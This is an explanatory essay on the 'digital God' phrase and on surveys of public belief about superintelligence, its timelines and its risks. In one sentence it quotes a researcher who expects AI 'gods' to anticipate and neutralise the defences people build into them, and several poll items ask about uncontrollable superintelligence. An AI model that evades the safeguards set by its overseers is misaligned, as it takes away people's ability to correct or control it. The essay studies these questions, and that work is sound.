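# Public Concern about Building Superintelligence and the Objection to a "Digital God"

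## What are people being asked about, and where does the phrase "digital God" come from?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several of the largest technology companies are trying to build it. Pollsters have asked people, mostly in the United States, whether the companies should, and most respondents do not want it built under present conditions. Some fear accidents or the loss of human control. Others object to superintelligence itself because they believe no machine should have the powers or the place of a God. Technologists and their critics have both called such a machine a "digital God".

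Discussions of superintelligence usually start from a lesser goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. Neither term has a settled definition. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which leaves out much of what people do with their minds. *The god in the machine*, a 2025 explainer in The Week, describes AGI as technology that can do almost anything a human can, including driving. It defines superintelligence as a machine that surpasses human intelligence in every way and can make its own decisions. The second condition has little to do with ability, since a machine could outthink everyone and still act only on instructions. *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, a 2026 German essay in taz, uses AGI and superintelligence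 as synonyms.

Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had together put more than $1 trillion towards AGI, according to The Week. Meta calls its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, produced with help from the company's Claude model. Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's division, then wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". According to *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (News, 2026), he meant systems that could outperform the best humans in virtually every field. He also criticised others in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left.

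### Three meanings of "digital God"

People use the phrase "digital God" for three different ideas, often without saying which they mean. It can mean a machine with godlike powers, one that knows or can do far more than any person. It can also mean a machine that people worship or obey. Or it can refer to the developers, who act like gods by creating minds or deciding everyone else's future.

Each of these could happen without the others. A machine could have enormous powers and no worshippers, and people could revere a fairly ordinary chatbot. A handful of executives could make decisions on behalf of all humanity while building something that turns out to be quite limited. A person who dislikes one of these prospects may not mind the others, so it matters which one a speaker or a survey question refers to.

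### How the phrase spread

The idea of building a god is an old joke. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God, and the machine replies that there is one now. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein recalls that his teacher, the atheist rabbi Sherwin Wine, liked to say that there was no God but that he had never ruled out a future one.

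The earliest formal use of the idea of a digital God came in 2015, when Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, registered a nonprofit religious corporation in California called Way of the Future. He was apparently serious, and The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* counts the corporation as the first church of AI. According to the filing, quoted in an essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School, the church would "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and improve society through worship of it.

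In 2017 Levandowski told the magazine Wired that the coming machine would "effectively be a god". He based this only on its intelligence. He did not mean that it would cause lightning or hurricanes, but asked what else to call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. Epstein recounts that Levandowski closed the church he had founded in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation. In November 2023 Levandowski announced a revival and said that, by his own count, a couple of thousand people were joining. By then he was claiming more for the objects of worship, which he said could "see everything, be everywhere, know everything". This is close to what theologians mean by omniscience and omnipresence, though he said only that they would "maybe" help and guide people.

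The phrase "digital god" seems to have spread mostly because of Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and helped found OpenAI. In April 2023, Musk told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson about late-night arguments over AI safety with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Musk said Page wanted "digital superintelligence, basically a digital god, if you will, as soon as possible", as transcribed in Futurism's *And, um, then he called me a speciesist*. When Musk asked how humanity would be all right, Page supposedly called him a speciesist, someone who unfairly favours their own species.

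"Digital god" is therefore Musk's description of what Page wanted, as the phrase "if you will" suggests. But according to a Twitter post that Futurism reproduced, Page told Musk outright that he planned to build a "Digital God". Fortune (2023) inserted the word "become" into the quotation, so that Page himself seemed to hope to turn into a digital god. A reader of Fortune would have no reason to suspect that Musk had been talking about a machine with godlike powers.

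Musk repeated the story under oath in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans so long as the AI survived. This is Musk's own account of private conversations, although he told Carlson that there had been witnesses. He also had a stake in the story, since the suit accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission and he testified that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult (Fortune, 2026).

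Another version of the phrase, "God-like AI", also dates from 2023. Ian Hogarth, an investor with stakes in more than 50 AI start-ups, proposed it in the Financial Times, arguing that "AGI" failed to convey the enormity of the technology. Al-Sibai, in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, quotes Hogarth's definition of a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision and can transform the world around it. The definition covers the machine's powers and does not mention worship. It also raises the meaning of AGI from a machine about as able as a person to one far more able than any person. Hogarth's anger was directed at the developers. It seemed "deeply wrong" to Hogarth that a few private companies could make decisions affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight. This comes close to accusing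 them of acting as gods, though Hogarth did not put it that way.

All three meanings turn up in one interview Musk gave in late 2026 to Liel Leibovitz of Tablet Magazine. The interview opened *God Coded*, an eight-part podcast in which, according to the John Templeton Foundation, technologists discuss how their views about God affect what they make. Leibovitz asked whether people were already idolatrous towards AI. "If we're not now, we probably will be," Musk answered, and retold the old joke about the machine that announces itself as God. He then predicted that some people would worship a superintelligence because its powers would make it "seem probably somewhat godlike", a remark quoted most fully in Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026).

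The makers became gods a little later. Leibovitz asked on what grounds anyone could rank human consciousness above a very advanced AI, if humans were not created in the image of God. Musk replied that perhaps they were, and that Tesla was making its humanoid robot, Optimus, in the image of humans. "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods," runs the line in Christian Today's *Were humans created in God's image?*

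News reports made these remarks slightly stronger. IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'*, based on a preview of the episode, gives the line about Optimus without "I guess". The Russian summary that opens Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026) says that people in general will come to worship AI, whereas Musk had spoken of some people. Freedom Bunker presented the forecast as a warning, but it hardly sounds like one in the interview. When Leibovitz asked whether the prospect was troubling, Musk said that people will worship practically anything, then applauded the creators of the universe for an "excellent reality".

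### Promise, warning and mockery

Few people have promised a digital God themselves. Levandowski did, but others have had the promise attributed to them, as Musk attributed it to Page. The remark in Epstein's essay that the inventor Ray Kurzweil would say God doesn't exist "yet" comes from Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon philosopher who was explaining how he and Kurzweil differ. Arc, a magazine on religion, lists Arthur Mensch, who heads the French AI company Mistral, among those who describe AI as "creating God", but Mensch was dismissing talk of AGI and added that as an atheist he did not believe in it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also used religious language when he told developers in 2024 that work on advanced AI felt like "being on the side of the angels", but he was flattering the builders rather than calling the machine a god.

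People have used the phrase far more often as a warning, as Musk did in his remark to Carlson and Hogarth did in his essay. The Irish Times (2025) compares Musk's "digital God" with "godlike", the word that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has used to describe the technology's capacities. The Week quotes the researcher Tamlyn Hunt, who expects AI "gods" to anticipate and neutralise any defences that people build into them. Robert Wright's book *The God Test*, which The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?* reviewed in August 2026, presents AI as both an opportunity and a threat.

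Mockery usually targets the developers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said of rivals who talk about building one true AI that "it's almost as if they think they're creating God", a line James Emery White quotes in a column on technology as a new faith. Zuckerberg was promoting Meta's own AI at the time, and Meta has since set up a laboratory with superintelligence in its name. The essay in taz makes fun of an industry that sells its product as an all-knowing, almost godlike being and, when that suits it better, as a punishing God. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, similarly mocks Altman as bearing the terrible burden of creating a God-like intelligence so that someone may restrain it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes the passage. These critics object to the godlike language itself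 because it makes the companies look more important than they are.

### How to read the surveys

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate the opinion of a population. In a random sample, every adult has a known chance of selection. A firm might, for example, pick home addresses at random and write to the people who live there. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers who have joined an online panel, usually for small payments. Opt-in polls are quick and cheap, but volunteers may differ from other people in ways that affect their answers, such as being more at ease with technology. A few also answer without reading the questions, which distorts results most when the opinion being measured is rare. If 3% of a panel answers "yes" to every question, a poll will show that 3% of the public worships AI even if nobody does.

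Pollsters correct some of the imbalance by weighting. If women make up 40% of a sample but 51% of the population, each woman's answer counts as 51/40, or about 1.28 answers, and each man's as 49/60, or about 0.82. Pollsters also weight by age, education, race and region. They cannot correct for a trait they have not measured, so a panel with the right number of women over 65 may still have too few who avoid the internet.

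The margin of error covers only the error due to chance in who gets sampled. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). About 95 in 100 such samples would fall within that distance of the true figure. With an even split, the margin is about 2 points for 2,000 people, 3 for 1,000, and 7 for a subgroup of 200. The difference between two polls has a larger margin than either poll alone, so a rise from 55% to 57% between two samples of 2,000 may not reflect a real change. Weighting widens the margin somewhat. The formula does not strictly apply to opt-in samples, and firms that report a margin for them are assuming that their weighted volunteers behave like a random sample.

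Wording can move answers by much more than 2 points, even when the policy is the same. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 54% of people with an opinion said the country should forbid public speeches against democracy, while 75% of those who got the other version said it should not allow them. Polls on superintelligence have the same problem with "prohibit" and "allow". The definition can also sway answers, because many respondents will meet the idea for the first time in the question. Describing a machine that "can make its own decisions", as The Week does, implies that nobody is in charge of it. Mentioning an end to disease makes people more favorable. Leaving out a "don't know" option also leads people to give opinions they did not have before the question.

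A poll's sponsor matters mainly because sponsors choose the wording. Groups that campaign against superintelligence have paid for some of the polls, and developers would have the opposite interest in any they paid for. Even when a good firm runs the poll and counts the answers honestly, the sponsor can choose the questions most likely to help its case or publish only the answers that do. A sponsored result deserves more trust when the full questionnaire is public, and still more when a pollster with no stake in the issue has asked the question differently and got a similar result.

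## What do people picture when they think of advanced AI?

Pollsters have seldom asked people how they imagine superintelligence. Most of the evidence is about AI in general. It shows what images people already have in mind when they are asked about superintelligence, but how they would picture superintelligence itself is partly guesswork.

### Metaphors for AI

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has the largest collection of these images. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They recruited about 1,000 people a month, though technical problems left four months without data. Participants read that some people use metaphors to describe abstract concepts like AI, then completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" with the best metaphor for how AI works. The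 researchers disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own. After all exclusions, 11,790 answers remained.

The monthly samples closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age, though they were opt-in. Three of the six authors worked at BetterUp, a coaching company.

To sort the answers, Cheng and colleagues first deleted terms such as "artificial intelligence" so that answers would not be grouped together just for sharing those words. They then used a language model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in which similar meanings produce similar numbers. After compressing each list to 20 numbers, they ran a clustering program, which put about 80% of the answers into 50 groups and left the rest unassigned. The researchers discussed and merged these groups until they agreed on 20 types. For example,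 "stringing together ideas" and "a chef combining ingredients" both went under "synthesizer". Finally, they added each leftover answer to the type whose average embedding was closest, provided the similarity was above 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. About one answer in ten remained unassigned.

The table gives the shares. A trend appears as rising or falling only where it was statistically significant.

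| Image of AI | Share of answers | Trend over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | no clear trend |
| Brain | 10% | no clear trend |
| Search engine | 9% | falling |
| Assistant | 8% | rising |
| Robot | 8% | rising |
| Computer | 7% | falling |
| Library | 5% | falling |
| Shaper of the future | 5% | no clear trend |
| Genie | 4% | no clear trend |
| Mirror | 4% | falling |
| Child | 4% | rising |
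| Synthesizer | 3% | falling |
| Teacher | 3% | rising |
| Friend | 2% | rising |
| Life form | 2% | no clear trend |
| Animal | 2% | no clear trend |
| Unexplored realm | 2% | no clear trend |
| God | 1% | rising |
| Folklore character | 1% | no clear trend |
| Thief | 0.5% | no clear trend |
| None of these | 10% | |

Most of these images are modest. Tools, search engines, computers and libraries make up 32% of the answers. Supernatural beings make up about 6%, even counting the wizards and fortune tellers filed under "genie" and the fairy godmothers and devils filed under "folklore character". Only 141 people compared AI to a God. The published examples of that comparison are about knowledge and power, as in "AI is like a God because It knows everything", and none mentions worship. One participant complained of a deity with enough data to make decisions on a grand scale but without the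 empathy to be fair to individuals. But people who chose the God image tended to trust AI more than others did.

The images also varied by race and gender. Non-white participants mentioned genies and gods more often than white participants, who were more likely to mention search engines. Men more often mentioned computers, search engines and teachers, while women and non-binary people more often mentioned robots and genies.

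The authors' main finding was that the images became more human-like over time. To measure this, they had a language model estimate how probable the words "he", "she" and "it" would be in place of "AI" in each answer, and calculated

*A* = log [ (*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it) ]

An answer counted as human-like if *A* was above zero. "AI is a teacher" counts because "He is a teacher" is much more probable than "It is a teacher". The share of human-like answers grew by 34% over the period in relative terms, which is much less than 34 percentage points. Warmth, meaning how friendly and well-intentioned the image sounded, rose by 41%, while competence fell by 8%.

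The warmth figure is weaker evidence than the human-likeness figure. The researchers scored each answer from −1 to 1 by comparing its embedding with those of words that psychologists associate with warm and cold people. A percentage change on this scale can look large because the average started near zero. The method also misclassified some answers, scoring "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm. These errors may cancel out across thousands of answers if they stayed about equally common from month to month. The human-likeness score measures whether people choose a role that a person could fill, but someone can call a program an assistant without believing that it has a mind.

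The God image also became more common, but it appeared only about a dozen times in each monthly sample of roughly 1,000. A few unusual answers could have produced much of the rise, particularly since it was one of 20 trends tested at once.

### After 2024

The last of these answers date from August 2024, before current models, and the study seems to have no later wave. The nearest thing to an update is Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Pew recruits its panel from random samples of the population, so it represents the country better than Prolific does, though only about 3% of the people originally approached took this survey.

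Pew Research Center (2026) asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind, and 29% named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Another 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, while 7% named images and videos and 3% named search engines. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, and there was no category for gods or genies.

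People may still have held such images. Pew asked for a *type* of AI, which prompts people to name a product, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked for a comparison. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT first may also think it resembles a genie. Because the questions differed, the matching 8% for robots is probably a coincidence. The Pew result does show that by 2026 the most familiar example of AI was a program that answers questions in a text box, and about half of American adults (49%) used one.

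### Robots before chatbots

Robots seem to have been more prominent in people's ideas of AI before ChatGPT. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) analysed an online survey of 1,078 people in the UK, which the market research firm GfK had run for the BBC. The sample came from a commercial panel and was weighted to match the population. Of the respondents, 85% had heard of AI. They were then asked how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 gave a description.

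The researchers judged 42% of the 622 descriptions plausible because they involved computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions. A quarter of the descriptions mentioned robots. Among everyone surveyed, about 24% gave a plausible definition and 14% mentioned robots. Many of the rest had not heard of AI or did not try to describe it.

Cave and colleagues thought robots were a poor description of AI, since many robots are not very intelligent and much AI has no body. They worried that picturing a body would draw attention to killer robots and away from problems such as biased algorithms. They also thought the image probably came from films. That is plausible, but only 14 people mentioned fiction, and two of them named *The Terminator*. People may still absorb an image from films without citing one.

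People could have a correct definition of AI and still have alarming ideas about what it might do. After an open question asking for a description of AI, the survey gave everyone who had heard of AI a definition and eight short scenarios. One was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us". Of those asked, 44% had come across this idea before, 45% were concerned about it, and 7% were excited. Some people had shown unease before reading any scenario, including 36 who answered the open question with little more than "scary" or "creepy".

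Most respondents (61.8%) also disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said nobody would ask them. Others said they lacked the technical knowledge, or that the technology would go ahead whatever anyone did. One respondent of about eighty asked who would listen to someone that age. Several blamed companies or government, though a few thought consumers could exert some pressure through what they bought. The question did not distinguish between AI in general and machines more powerful than people, so the answers cannot show whether people felt more helpless about such machines.

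### How people think a chatbot works

Using chatbots has not given most people an accurate idea of how they work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research questioned 2,301 American adults and published the data. Punya Mishra, an education researcher, reanalysed them in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Almost everyone knew what chatbots do: 86% said that they write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew how. Asked what happens when a chatbot answers a question, people chose as follows:

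- 45% said that it looks up the exact answer in a database.
- 28% said that it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned.
- 21% said that it follows a script of prewritten responses.
- 6% said that a human being writes each answer.

Mishra counts only the answer about guessing words as correct. Regular users did no better than the public as a whole; 27% chose that answer and 44% chose the database.

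People were somewhat better informed about training. Among respondents, 39% chose the most accurate option, that the systems had read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought that programmers had written down rules for how to write, and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. About half (51%) knew that a "hallucination" is something an AI system has made up. 52% of non-users knew this, compared with 49% of users, but that gap is smaller than the survey's 3.2-point margin of error for the whole sample.

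It may be unfair to call 72% of Americans wrong. Many chatbots by then could search the web before answering, so "looking up" describes part of what users saw. Knowing that a language model produces text by predicting the next word also gives a reader little idea of what the model can do. The four shares add up to 100%, which suggests that people had no "don't know" option, and some who picked the database may have been choosing the least strange of four unfamiliar answers. The 6% who chose a human writer were spread fairly evenly across the population. Careless clicking would produce that pattern, but real misunderstanding might too.

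Still, the database answer was the most popular by a wide margin, and it fits the metaphors of search engines and libraries. This belief may affect how people imagine more advanced AI. A better database holds more facts and finds them faster, but it does not invent a plan or work out how to stop someone from switching it off. Scripts and hand-written rules imply that programmers have decided in advance what the machine will do. People with these beliefs could find warnings about losing control of superintelligence hard to understand, or assume they are about a different kind of machine. The Searchlight data cannot show whether this happens, because Mishra did not report whether people's answers about chatbots were related to their views on more powerful AI.

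AI professionals do not agree on a picture either. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of people who work in AI, held in 2021 and 2023. It found AI presented as everything from an ordinary software tool to a human-like coworker or companion. The interviews do not show how common each view is among the public. But if people in the industry disagree about whether AI is more like a tool or a mind, survey respondents would not necessarily share a single picture even if they knew more about the technology.

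### Autonomy and sentience

The image of AI as a mind combines several ideas. Film robots usually act on their own decisions and have feelings, though a machine could in principle have one capacity without the other. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments designed to separate the two, with 2,702 American adults recruited through Prolific. It defines autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Three of the four authors work at the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies the moral standing of AI.

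Participants in both experiments read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that did calculations and searched for information. In the first experiment, half of the 254 participants read that Corion could turn itself on, act independently and change its own goals. When a breeze cooled the room, for example, this Corion switched itself on, dropped its calculations and decided to read about wind. The other half read that Corion could do none of this. In the second experiment, with 256 new participants, the descriptions differed only in whether Corion could feel things, such as intense pleasure in the breeze.

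Participants readily inferred sentience from autonomy and vice versa, though nothing in the descriptions required either inference. Those who read about an autonomous Corion rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those who read about a Corion without autonomy. Those who read about a sentient Corion rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than the comparison group did.

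Both descriptions made people see AI in general as slightly more of a threat, for instance to future generations, by around half a point on a seven-point scale. But since people had inferred autonomy from sentience, the second experiment could not show which trait had worried them. The third and fourth experiments, with 741 and 1,451 participants, therefore described Corion as having both traits, one of them or neither. Autonomy again increased the sense of threat, while sentience had no detectable effect on it. Sentience did much more than autonomy to make people see a mind in Corion, and tended to do more to make them think that AIs deserve fair treatment.

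Autonomy therefore appears to be the more worrying trait, although the evidence from the four experiments is limited. In the largest, autonomy accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in perceived threat, and the result was barely statistically significant. The authors also note that the third experiment took place after ChatGPT had become prominent, so the news may have changed people's reactions. In every version, Corion was also presented somewhat like a human employee. It had a boss and colleagues, and its boss made it work overtime after it was blamed for a mistake.

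Greater fear did not consistently increase support for bans. Describing Corion as autonomous did not affect support in any experiment. Describing it as sentient increased support in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. The questions covered bans on developments such as sentient AI and AI-enhanced humans, so the results provide little direct evidence about support for a ban on superintelligence. People's views on policy may also depend on much more than a single story about an office assistant.

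### What a question about superintelligence measures

Suppose a pollster asks three people whether companies should be allowed to build superintelligence. One imagines the Terminator and says no. Another imagines a search engine that never gets anything wrong and sees no reason to object. The third imagines a conscious being and says no because it might suffer. The pollster will record two opponents and one supporter, though each pictured a different machine and the two opponents would want different safeguards.

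Most pollsters define the term in the question, which narrows the range of machines that people might have in mind but also supplies a picture to those who had none. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, asked about a future in which "computers/robots" can match people in "all types of jobs", which include plumbing and nursing as well as office work. The wording gave people who had been thinking of a chatbot a reason to think of a robot. The Week's definition of superintelligence describes a machine that can make its own decisions, the trait that raised the sense of threat in the Corion experiments.

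A pollster could define superintelligence purely by ability, and some respondents would still assume it had feelings or independence, much as participants assumed a Corion was autonomous when they knew only that it was sentient. Polls that give a definition therefore measure reactions to the machine described and to whatever each person adds to it, rather than opinions people already held about superintelligence.

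Definitions probably matter less for familiar subjects. Until 2026, Pew Research Center introduced its question about how much people had heard of AI with a sentence explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks humans typically do. When Pew dropped the sentence, the share who had heard a lot went from 47% to 48%. But the question measured only awareness, and the two surveys were eight months apart. The result also may not apply to superintelligence, which nobody has encountered, because most people had already encountered AI in some form.

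In the British survey, Cave and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by asking people to describe AI in their own words before giving them a definition, which showed what people thought AI was. A poll on superintelligence could begin the same way, then randomly give each half of the sample one of two definitions that differ only in whether the machine sets its own goals. The difference between the two groups' answers would directly measure the effect of the wording.

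## Do people believe that superintelligence can be built, and how soon?

In some polls about a quarter of people believe that AI will ever match or exceed human abilities, and in others about two thirds do. Much of the difference arises because some pollsters asked whether such machines are possible, while others asked whether they will exist, how likely they are or when they will arrive. The answers matter partly because people who think superintelligence will never exist may demand less of the developers trying to build it.

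### The main surveys

GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports the earliest of these surveys, from 2018, in which 2,000 Americans estimated the chance that machines with broadly human-level abilities would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years. *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) compares two groups of nearly 500 American adults each, the first from March 2021 and the second from April 2023. Also in 2023, the Sentience Institute asked Americans for forecasts as part of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey.

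The Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?*, probably has the best sample. Researchers at Umeå University invited 4,046 randomly chosen adults to take part between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did.

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, paid an online polling service to survey Americans in mid-2025 and again some months later, and published the results in *My hobby* under the name nablatheta. The service's terms forbade Gao to name it alongside the results, so others can't easily check the figures. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) interviewed 1,770 US adults online in October. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reports their answers about AI.

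| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI, US, 2018 | The chance that machines will do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person | Median answers: 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038, 88% by 2068 |
| Jones and Skiena, US, 2021 and 2023 | Whether it is possible to build a computer system that can do any intellectual task a human can | Agreement rose |
| AIMS, US, 2023 | When AGI and superintelligence will arrive (no definitions given) | Median answers: 2 years for AGI, 5 for superintelligence |
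| Swedish survey, 2024 | Whether AI will eventually produce machines that can do every type of job as well as people | 28.4% said it will |
| Swedish survey, 2024 | Whether it will lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control" | 33.9% said it will |
| Gao, US, 2025 and rerun | Whether superhuman AI, as described to respondents, will ever be possible | 25% said yes, then 35% |
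| Yahoo/YouGov, US, 2025 | How likely it is that AI "will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can" | 64% said somewhat or very likely |
| Yahoo/YouGov, US, 2025 | How likely it is that AI will keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence" | 61% said somewhat or very likely |

### Possible, likely or certain

A question about whether superintelligence is possible should get more agreement than one about whether it will exist, since anyone who expects it must also think it possible. Yet Gao's first figure is lower than both Swedish figures. Opinion may differ between the two countries. The questions also differed, since Gao asked about AI beyond human ability and the first Swedish question was about machines that only equal people.

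Undecided respondents may also account for some of the gap. Gao offered "not sure" on other questions in the series, and many respondents chose it. If this question had the same option, some of the 75% who did not say yes were undecided rather than convinced that superhuman AI is impossible.

The Swedish respondents could answer only that AI will or will not lead to such machines, so those who were unsure had to guess or leave the question blank. About 9% gave no usable answer. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions when they have that option. Swedes who thought the chance was 40% presumably had to answer "will not", as did those who thought the idea absurd.

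GovAI avoided that problem by asking for percentages. Three quarters of its respondents gave at least a 30% chance that machines would beat the median person at *almost* all economically relevant tasks by 2028, and three quarters gave at least a 70% chance by 2068. These forecasts are much bolder than the Swedish answers, although they are six years older. But GovAI's target was easier, because the Swedish question required machines to manage every job. GovAI's format has its own problems. Some people write 50% when they have no idea, and a series of dates running to 2068 may suggest that only the timing is uncertain.

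Yahoo/YouGov had people rate each statement separately, so they could agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. According to Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% of respondents must therefore have called both statements likely. Some may have thought each had a fair chance of coming true, which "somewhat likely" permits. Others may have agreed with whatever sounded reasonable. A newspaper could accurately report that most Americans hold either view.

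The finding that 64% expected AI to perform any intellectual task is easier to reconcile with the 61%, because a machine could equal people at everything without ever surpassing them.

Few people reject the idea when "never" is one of several options. Among Britons, YouGov found that 20% doubted robots would ever overtake human intelligence, 38% thought they would in time and 21% thought they already had. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023) gives similar results from a YouGov poll in which 50% said that robots would be able to develop higher intelligence than humans and 19% said the opposite. People can say that robots "will be able to" do something without believing that they will do it. Accepting that a machine could be more intelligent than people is also easier than accepting that it could do every job, including plumbing. Both differences make the British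 share of sceptics look small next to the 72% of Swedes who said "will not".

### Terms without definitions

The AIMS forecasts are the most dramatic of these results. If the median respondent had been right, AGI would have arrived in 2025 and superintelligence would follow in 2028. The survey left its terms undefined in order to record what people already understood by them. That is reasonable, but it makes the forecasts hard to interpret.

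The survey also asked about "human-level artificial intelligence", and the median forecast was five years, the same as for superintelligence, which would be far more capable. The median forecast for AGI was three years earlier, although AGI and human-level AI are nearly the same thing under the usual definitions. Many respondents had probably never heard of AGI and may have taken "general" to mean that AI would be in general use, which was a modest prediction by 2023.

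Even specialists do not always know what AGI stands for. In late 2024, Gao informally asked 38 people at NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, and only 63% knew. One wrong answer was "Amazon general intelligence". The public is unlikely to do better. The meaning of "superintelligence" is easier to guess, so the five-year forecast is probably more informative than the two-year one.

The second Swedish question combines superintelligence with the loss of human control, so a person who expects superintelligence but thinks people will control it has to say "will not". Of those who answered, 33.9% said "will", so at least that share expect superintelligence, provided they took the question literally.

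Many people may have been expressing a general feeling about whether AI will turn out badly rather than a view about what engineers can build. More Swedes expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines able to do every job, which is possible if the superintelligence cannot do physical work but still looks odd. The researchers also used five of the questions to sort respondents into groups with similar answers. In the largest and most optimistic group, 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence, compared with 65% in the next largest, which also mostly expected mass unemployment and serious damage to democracy. Some of that difference is built in, because the superintelligence question helped to define the groups.

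### How "never" changes a forecast

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from earliest to latest, so one person who says "a million years" cannot distort it. But because "never" is not a number, pollsters who want a median must either treat it as later than every date or leave it out.

Suppose eleven people say how many years it will take to build superintelligence. Seven give numbers: 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 30 and 50. The other four say "never". If the pollster ranks "never" above every number, the median is the sixth answer, 30 years. If the pollster drops the "never" answers, the median falls to 5 years, the fourth of the remaining seven, even though nobody has changed their mind.

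Dropping the "never" answers can also hide a change of opinion. Suppose one of the four sceptics is persuaded that superintelligence will arrive and now says 40 years. The median among those who give a number rises from 5 years to 7.5, halfway between the two middle answers. A newspaper could then report that people expect superintelligence later than before, although the only change is that one more person expects it.

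The Swedish results show how large the effect can be with real data. The researchers counted everyone who said "will not" as "never", and published the full distribution:

| Expected arrival | Machines able to do all jobs | Uncontrollable superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 1–5 years | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| 6–10 years | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| 11–15 years | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 16–20 years | 3.1% | 6.1% |
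| More than 20 years | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Never | 71.6% | 66.1% |

When all respondents are counted, the median answer to both questions is "never". Among those who gave a date, the median is in the 11-to-15-year range for machines able to do all jobs and about 15 years for uncontrollable superintelligence. If the AIMS medians cover only people who gave a number, they too reflect the expectations of people who think the technology will arrive, not of the public as a whole.

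The Swedish paper's abstract is wrong to put AGI more than 20 years away. In the table, only 5.4% of respondents chose that answer, about a fifth of those who expected AGI at all. More chose 6 to 10 years, and altogether about 13% expected machines that can do every job to arrive within a decade. Uncontrollable superintelligence seemed further off, since nearly a third of the people who expected it chose more than 20 years. Of these believers in superintelligence, older people had a weak tendency to expect it sooner, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly had a weak tendency to expect it later.

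Americans seem to expect superintelligence sooner than Swedes do. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. In Sweden, 9.5% expected uncontrollable superintelligence within ten years. Some of that gap is probably because the Swedish question specified that the superintelligence would be uncontrollable. The American survey was also later, so AI had had more time to improve.

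### Comparisons with experts

Reports on these surveys often compare the public with AI researchers, but the two groups usually answered different questions. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans in every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. The combined forecast for when machines could fully automate every occupation reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later, although a machine that is better than people at every task ought to be able to do every job.

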